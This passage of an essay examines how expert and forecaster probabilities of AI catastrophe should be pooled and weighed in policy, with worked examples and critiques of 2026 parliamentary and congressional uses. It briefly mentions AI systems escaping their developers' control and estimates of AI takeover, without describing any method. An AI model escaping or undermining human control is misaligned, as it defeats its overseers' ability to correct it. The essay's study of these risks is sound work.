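Philosophers have debated the same problem without the mathematics of averages. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, holds that the number of people who share a view is weak evidence for it unless those people are independent, but philosophers disagree about what independence requires.

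Suppose two researchers, Mira and Tom, read the same paper and are persuaded that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. If Mira accepts 80% of sound papers and 40% of unsound ones, learning that she accepts this one should double the odds that it is sound (0.8 / 0.4 = 2). How much Tom's agreement should change the odds further depends on how he reached his opinion.

| How Tom came to agree | Chance that he agrees if the paper is sound / unsound, given that Mira accepts it | Chance that the paper is sound, starting from 50% |
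|---|---|---|
| He judged it separately and is as reliable as Mira | 80% / 40% | 80% |
| He judged it himself but tends to overlook the same flaws as Mira | 90% / 70% | 72% |
| He accepts whatever Mira accepts | 100% / 100% | 67% |

The chance is also 67% with Mira alone, so Tom adds nothing in the last case. Alvin Goldman argued in 2001 that a follower who would agree with a leader whether the leader was right or wrong gives no further evidence, and neither do a thousand such followers. Goldman would therefore ask whether Tom would have rejected the paper if it had been bad. Mira and Tom have never met, but if both accept anything by a certain famous author, they are followers of that author and count as one judgment.

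Jennifer Lackey objects that relying on someone else is rarely that blind. People who depend on a source may still check its reliability, watch for reasons to doubt it and take responsibility for what they believe. Lackey argues that such people's agreement can count even though they didn't reach it independently. On this view, Tom's agreement adds something if he read the paper critically. That seems right as far as it goes, and it fits most AI researchers better than the picture of a guru with disciples. But even careful checking by Tom adds little if he looks for exactly the flaws that Mira has already checked for and neither can see the others.

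Zach Barnett proposes a test for this case, which is to ask how predictable the agreement was. If anyone who knew Mira and Tom could have been certain beforehand that they would reach the same verdict, the two verdicts are worth only as much as one. The less certain their agreement was, the more the second verdict is worth. This explains why two researchers from rival schools who both accept a paper are more convincing than two from the same laboratory. The test works only if both people are reliable, because a verdict Tom reached by tossing a coin would be unpredictable but still worthless.

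On all three views, the answer depends on how Mira and Tom would have responded to a different paper, which their actual opinions don't reveal. An organiser could learn something about this by giving panel members several arguments about AI, some with deliberate flaws, and recording who notices which flaws. If everyone missed the same ones, the panel would contain far fewer independent judgments than members.

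Careful readers can also check only what is on the page. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the paper uses bad data that no reader could detect and that would make its conclusion worthless. A hundred independent readers could make it almost certain that the reasoning is valid, but confidence that the paper has established its conclusion could not rise above 90%. Like the ceiling of 1/ρ, this limit comes from error that everyone shares.

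### When two answers of 5% should not average to 5%

If two people have separate evidence pointing the same way, their combined forecast should be more extreme than either person's own, because together they have a stronger case than either has alone. A simple average doesn't reflect this, since the average of two identical forecasts is the same forecast. Statisticians call the adjustment extremizing, and it usually means pushing the average towards 0 or 1.

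*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains why an average can fall short. Suppose two experts are forecasting a quantity. They share one piece of information that justifies raising the forecast by 2, and each has a private piece that justifies raising it by another 4. Both say +6, so their average is +6, but someone with all three pieces would say 2 + 4 + 4 = +10. The average is too low because it counts each private piece at half its value. If the experts had shared all their information, they could also both have said +6, and the average would have been correct. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so combining them correctly requires knowing how much the experts' information overlaps.

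*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) models how the correlation between similar experts' forecasts, ρ, affects the way they should be combined. When ρ = 0, each forecast keeps its full weight and their evidence adds up. As ρ rises, an analyst should extremize the combined forecast less, until at ρ = 1 a large number of experts provide no more evidence than one.

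Pooling estimates of AI extinction is further complicated because whether the combined probability should be higher or lower than the individual estimates depends on where people started. Suppose two researchers start from the same probability, look at separate evidence and both arrive at 5%. The strength of each one's evidence is the odds at 5% divided by the starting odds. An analyst should multiply the starting odds by that factor twice, which gives a probability above 5% if the researchers started below 5%, and below 5% if they started above it.

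| Where both started | Each arrives at | Combined, if their evidence is separate | Combined, if their evidence is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 22% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 1.1% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.3% | 5% |

In the first row, the odds rose from 1/99 to 1/19, a factor of 5.2. Applying that factor twice to the starting odds gives 0.27, or a probability of 22%. In the other rows the evidence lowered the odds, so applying it twice should lower them further. A rule that pushes every forecast away from 50% assumes the case in the last row. It would turn the AI Impacts survey's median of 5% into a fraction of a percent, even if most respondents had started near 1% and become more worried as they learned more.

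Treating shared evidence as separate gives more absurd results as the group grows. If ten AI researchers had each moved from 1% to 5%, combining their estimates this way would give a probability of more than 99.99%. That figure isn't credible, because the ten would mostly have seen the same systems and read the same arguments.

Extremizing can work on questions about elections or wars, where forecasters may have different local knowledge and an analyst can use past outcomes to decide how far to move the pooled probability. There are no such outcomes for AI catastrophe. A survey could at least ask respondents what probability they started from and which evidence changed it. Without those answers, an analyst can't tell whether to raise, lower or keep a median of 5%.

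## How much weight the figures should carry in policy

Officials quote probabilities of AI catastrophe, though nobody can say how many independent judgments they contain. Soon after Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon posted their warnings in September 2026, BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reported growing calls in Congress for regulation. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Senator Sanders would bring senators of both parties together with Geoffrey Hinton and two other speakers. The weight the figures deserve depends on both their quality and the decision an official wants to make with them.

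### Four official uses in 2026

| Occasion | Figure | Pool | How the speaker or document described the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Lords debate, 8 January | 10–25% chance of AI destroying humanity | Dario Amodei | "The CEO of Anthropic" |
| House of Lords debate, 29 January | At least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to a majority | 162 researchers | "A 2022 survey of AI researchers" |
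| Draft US Senate bill, March | 10–20% chance of AI wiping us out | Geoffrey Hinton | By name |
| New York City Council hearing, October | "More likely than not" that humanity loses control | Jacob Coxon | He testified in person |

Three of the four pools contain one person, and none of the figures came with a deadline.

Lord Strasburger's figure was the only one that came from a group. According to Hansard (2026), the record of the British Parliament, he didn't name the survey or give its size. It was almost certainly the AI Impacts survey, and his claim rests on the 162 people who answered its question about losing control of AI. He could have made a better-supported claim from the larger 2023 round. He also cited "reviews of expert reviews" that put existential catastrophe at 5% to 20%, but that description is too vague to trace to any group of respondents.

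Hansard (2026) records Lord Fairfax quoting Amodei's range three weeks earlier. The range dates from 2023 and may refer to something broader than the destruction of humanity. Fairfax thanked ControlAI for help with his speech. The House of Lords Library describes ControlAI as a nonprofit that wants a ban on superintelligent AI, so a campaign group may have chosen the evidence. Fairfax deserves credit for disclosing its help. In its own briefing for the same debate, the Library gave no probability and explained that experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk.

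Hinton's figure appears in the findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill by Sanders that would halt the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. The figure is one of ten statements by or about prominent people, most of which concern jobs, and removing it would not change what the bill does. Six months later, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a far stricter measure, a permanent ban on superintelligence. The announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, bases its case on recent incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control and gives no probability.

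New York council members heard from the forecaster directly. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon limited his forecast to "the current path", a condition people usually leave out. Another witness, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't tell the council how big the risk is, so the only estimates came from people who had left such companies.

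### The argument for giving the figures no weight

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. They start from a principle of legitimacy, that a government owes a justification to the people it restricts and should not act on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A forecaster could justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a record of accurate forecasts, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three are missing for AI extinction.

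Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it.

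A Metaculus employee replied that many serious risks have this problem. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons, and the nuclear policy scholar James Acton compared forecasting their next use to predicting a modern US election from the results before 1804. Governments plan for nuclear war anyway. The employee also cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a forecasting success. Metaculus users gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before it began, when newspapers were still contradicting one another.

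The Ukraine example shows that a crowd can forecast well without a clear reference class when new evidence keeps arriving. This is a better reason to trust forecasts about next year's AI systems than forecasts about extinction, because far less evidence arrives about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of a reference class a matter of degree, and an uncertain estimate may sometimes still be better than none.

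Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids, whose risk can be estimated from theory. Astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and physicists can estimate how much dust it would take to ruin the world's harvests. No such equations exist for technological progress or governments. But titotal points out that nobody has data on whether humanity would manage to deflect an asteroid, so even the estimate for the best-understood threat to human survival includes a guess.

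Some estimates also deserve more weight than others, even though none rests on a tested theory. The public can examine the six premises behind Carlsmith's estimate, as the principle about legitimacy requires, but has nothing similar to examine for Hinton's 10 to 20%.

Without past cases or a theory to work from, forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' answers for extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters answered 1% or less. Track records may not show whose judgement is better, because someone who greatly exaggerates small risks could still have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment in which two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%.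 If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million questions for the logarithmic score to show reliably who is better, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

Those numbers are so large because only 1% of the questions concern events with a probability below 1%. An organiser could ask about nothing else. If 300 unrelated events each have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen. A forecaster who entered 1% for each would have given that result a probability of

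0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%,

so the record would favour the better forecaster by about 20 to 1. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore detectable. What nobody can check is whether skill with, say, rare equipment failures carries over to AI extinction, and on that point Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

They do accept forecasts of AI milestones, where skill can be measured. The Metaculus employee would go further and distrust the risk estimates of anyone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress. In the tournament, however, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on extinction.

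### Ignorance and safety

Even if every premise holds, governments can't conclude that AI is safe, because a forecast of 0.01% has no better reference class, theory or track record supporting it than one of 10%. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor call restrictions on AI development unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", which is a judgement about a risk they say nobody can estimate.

Their defence is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That is a reasonable rule about who has to argue first, but it isn't evidence about AI. If the danger is real, waiting for proof will harm people who never agreed to it.

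Ignorance doesn't justify a high number either. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely the Yellowstone supervolcano is to have a huge, crater-forming eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to rule the eruption out with 99% confidence, so he answers 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed, who believes he is being humble, has overestimated the risk by a factor of about 700.

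Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Few people would object to starting with those. But the hard decisions are about measures that are worthwhile only if the risk is substantial, and officials need some idea of how large the risk is to make them.

### Expert panels in other fields

Engineers, volcanologists and public health agencies have faced similar decisions for decades, and many use structured expert judgment. Their panels often have only about 5 to 20 members, which isn't a weakness in itself because the organisers want careful assessments of evidence, not a representative sample of a profession. A small panel can also provide as much independent judgment as a large survey whose respondents share the same errors.

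The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, which weights each expert by their performance on a test. The experts answer questions from their own field whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. For each question, an expert gives three numbers: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert's probabilities are accurate, the true values for 20 questions should fall into the four resulting intervals about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times.

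| True values that fell | Below the low number | Between low and middle | Between middle and high | Above the high number | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated expert | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Overconfident expert | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

The accuracy score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would deviate at least this far from the expected pattern by chance. The overconfident expert's ranges should have contained 18 of the 20 true values but contained only 12, which would rarely happen by chance. A second score rewards narrow ranges, since otherwise experts could pass by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The product of the two scores determines each expert's weight, and anyone whose accuracy score is below a cutoff gets no weight. If these two experts gave equally narrow ranges, the first would get more than 150 times as much weight as the overconfident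 one.

Such extreme weights could reflect only luck on the test. Abigail Colson and Cooke checked this in 2017 by setting the weights with some of the test questions and scoring the panel on the rest. Weighted panels scored better than equally weighted ones on a combined measure of accuracy and narrowness in 26 of 33 studies.

In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's method with 22 specialists to estimate how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For 5°C of warming, the panel's median estimate was a rise of 51 centimetres from the ice sheets by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. People who design sea defences need that upper figure more than the median. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change drew on the study in 2021, but kept the resulting projections apart from its main ones and labelled them "low confidence", so policymakers got the figures with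 a warning about how much to rely on them.

| | Ice-sheet study, 2019 | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered | 22 | 2,637 on extinction | 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters on AI extinction |
| Preparation | Workshops | A median of 16 minutes for the whole survey | Typically dozens of hours |
| Test questions in the expert's own field | Yes | No | Some forecasts can now be scored |
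| Weights | Based on the test | Equal | Equal |

The safeguard most obviously missing from AI pools is a test of the forecasters' accuracy. Superforecasters come closest to having passed one, but mostly on politics and economics. An organiser could easily write test questions about AI companies' revenues, reported AI incidents or the scores of unreleased models. Weighting forecasters by their results would probably improve forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, but it might do little for estimates of extinction risk.

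In *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy* (2014), Granger Morgan, an engineer who spent much of his career eliciting probabilities from experts, warns against expecting too much of these methods. He says elicitation should not be used as a low-cost substitute for research. He also asks whether a subject has experts who can predict it, since people can know a great deal about something and still be unable to predict it, especially when the outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave. AI catastrophe is a poor subject for elicitation by this standard because it depends on what companies, governments and future machines do, whereas ice obeys physics, even if glaciologists don't fully understand it.

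Morgan prefers numbers to vague words such as "likely". Coxon's "more likely than not" is at least clearer than most such phrases, since it means more than 50%. When experts disagree about how the world works, Morgan advises analysts to run the calculation separately for each view and see whether the decision changes, rather than average their estimates.

### Separating ignorance from chance

The methods so far all produce probabilities. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) objects that a single probability mixes up chance and ignorance. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 17%. Up to four sides could have one, since only two are certainly blank, so the Plausibility of a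 star is 67%. You would probably put the probability at 33%, because a third of the sides you have seen have a star.

Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and Plausibility is 1 minus the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. Lohn proposes recording an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is C / (C + N), so very different states of knowledge can produce the same probability.

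| Expert who answers "25%" | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has all the relevant evidence | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Has almost no evidence | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% |

An official should treat these two people differently, because more research can't help the first but could move the second's estimate almost anywhere. The same idea may explain part of the disagreement in the 2023 project, where 11 sceptics and 11 worried people began with medians of 0.1% and 25% respectively. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics also had strong evidence against it and the worried people had hardly any evidence either way. But Lohn thinks, based on the groups' stated reasons, that their Beliefs did differ.

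Combining experts' estimates is harder. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, the combined figure depends on what the other 85% and 80% represent.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

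In the first row, the only way to have no evidence of catastrophe is for both experts to be uninformative, which gives 1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 32%. In the other rows the experts partly contradict each other. The overlap in favour of catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.20 = 3%, and the contradictions come to

0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 29%.

Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and scales up the rest, so 3% becomes 0.03 / 0.71 = 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance, which raises Plausibility to 32%.

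Both rules assume that the experts have separate evidence. When experts judge the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average.

Lohn admits that the rules can give strange and varied results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Publishing such figures is also risky, because reporters who turned "more than 10%" into "one in ten" would be eager to quote a Plausibility of 99.7%. The most useful part of the brief needs no mathematics. Lohn wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability and to add two questions that a city council could put to a witness in a minute: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

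### When the choice of pool changes a decision

An official can use a probability only by comparing it with some threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered a p(doom) of 15% optimistic, but they would use that word only for a figure a thousand times lower.

Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L. A measure costs C and removes a fraction f of the expected loss. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the total is p(1 − f)L + C. The measure therefore pays if C is less than pfL, or

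p > C / (fL).

For illustration, if each of 8 billion lives is valued at $1.25 million, L is $10,000 trillion. If each measure removes 10% of the risk, fL is $1,000 trillion. The table shows results for each of the two tournament medians for AI extinction by 2100 separately, as Morgan advises.

| Cost of the measure | Threshold | Superforecasters, 0.38% | AI experts, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | Pays | Pays |
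| $10 trillion | 1% | Does not pay | Pays |
| $100 trillion | 10% | Does not pay | Does not pay |

The experts' and superforecasters' medians are nearly eight times apart, but choosing one over the other changes the result of this calculation only for measures that cost between $3.8 trillion and $30 trillion.

If the pool does matter, Narayanan and Kapoor would lean towards the superforecasters, because earlier research found that trained generalists forecast better than specialists. But the specialists were more accurate on the tournament's own questions about AI progress. Neither set of results covers extinction, so an official in the middle row has no good reason to rely entirely on one group.

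The other assumptions deserve at least as much scrutiny. If the measures removed 1% of the risk instead of 10%, the thresholds would rise to 1%, 10% and 100%, and the two groups would disagree about the cheapest measure, which costs $1 trillion. The result also depends on how long a measure works. The medians cover the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, so if the risk were spread evenly, a measure that worked for only five years could act on a risk of about 0.02% by the superforecasters' estimate and 0.19% by the experts'. With the threshold back at 0.1%, the groups would again disagree about the $1 trillion measure.

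A median also hides estimates that would support a different decision. At least a quarter of the tournament's AI experts gave a probability of 12% or more, which is high enough to justify even the $100 trillion measure. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median for extinction or disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so the mean would justify that measure but the median would not.

Lord Strasburger used a different kind of threshold when he told the Lords that "even a 1% risk would be unthinkable in aviation". Aviation regulators set a limit first and make the manufacturer show that an aircraft meets it. For a catastrophic failure, the usual limit is about one in a billion per flight hour. If AI were held to a standard even remotely like that, the difference between 0.38% and 3% wouldn't matter, because both are far too high. Manufacturers can show that an aircraft is safe with tests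 and engineering models, but nobody yet knows how to do the same for a future superintelligence.

The formula leaves out a good deal:

- A measure may increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development. In that case f is negative and no probability can justify the cost.
- The formula needs the probability without the measure. Forecasters may give a low figure because they expect governments to act, and an official who cites it as a reason for doing nothing would be removing its basis.
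- L has no agreed value. If it includes everyone who might ever live, the threshold falls almost to zero and nearly any measure passes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes belief in God rational however unlikely God is.
- Costs and benefits fall on different people. A company that has to withdraw a model pays at once, while the benefit, if there is one, is spread over everybody.
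- Governments can start with a measure that is easy to reverse, learn from it and decide again. That makes a temporary restriction more attractive than a permanent one with the same expected cost.

Survey organisers can supply some of the missing numbers by asking about specific conditions. In the 272-expert study by MIT and the University of Queensland, the estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% with pragmatic safeguards. If the experts judged both situations well, the safeguards would cut the risk by about 44%, which is the value of f. Answers like these are more useful to an official choosing between policies than an overall p(doom).

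### What an official should ask for

Narayanan and Kapoor want every forecast to come with an account of its method and evidence. They praise the tournament for publishing its forecasters' reasons, but think policymakers should ignore surveys that only add up researchers' numbers. That is too strict, since such a survey is still evidence of what researchers believe. An official can use either kind of figure responsibly if these facts stand beside it:

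1. The event, in the words of the original question, and the deadline. If there was no deadline, the official should say so.
2. The date of the answers, and any condition, such as "no new safeguards".
3. Who the people were, how many the organisers invited and how many answered this particular question.
4. The rule that combined the answers, and the range of the middle half.
5. The main evidence for and against the outcome, or a statement that the forecaster gave none.
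6. Who organised and paid for the work, and who brought the figure to the official's attention.

Stating a study's definition of catastrophe alongside its figure would prevent many mistakes. When the University of Queensland (2026) announced the 272-expert study, it reported that experts saw at least a 10% probability of "catastrophic outcomes from AI over the next 5 years". A minister who repeated only that sentence would leave out the study's broad definition of a catastrophe, which doesn't require any deaths.

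Most of the list fits into a short speech. Lord Strasburger could have told the Lords that AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 machine learning researchers in 2022 and 738 responded. He could have added that 162 of them answered a question about human extinction, or similarly permanent disempowerment, caused by a failure to control AI. Their median estimate was 10%, with no deadline, and the median for a more general version of the question was 5%. Saying this would have taken about half a minute of the four minutes each speaker had. His listeners could still have supported a moratorium, but they would have known that the "majority" was about 80 people.
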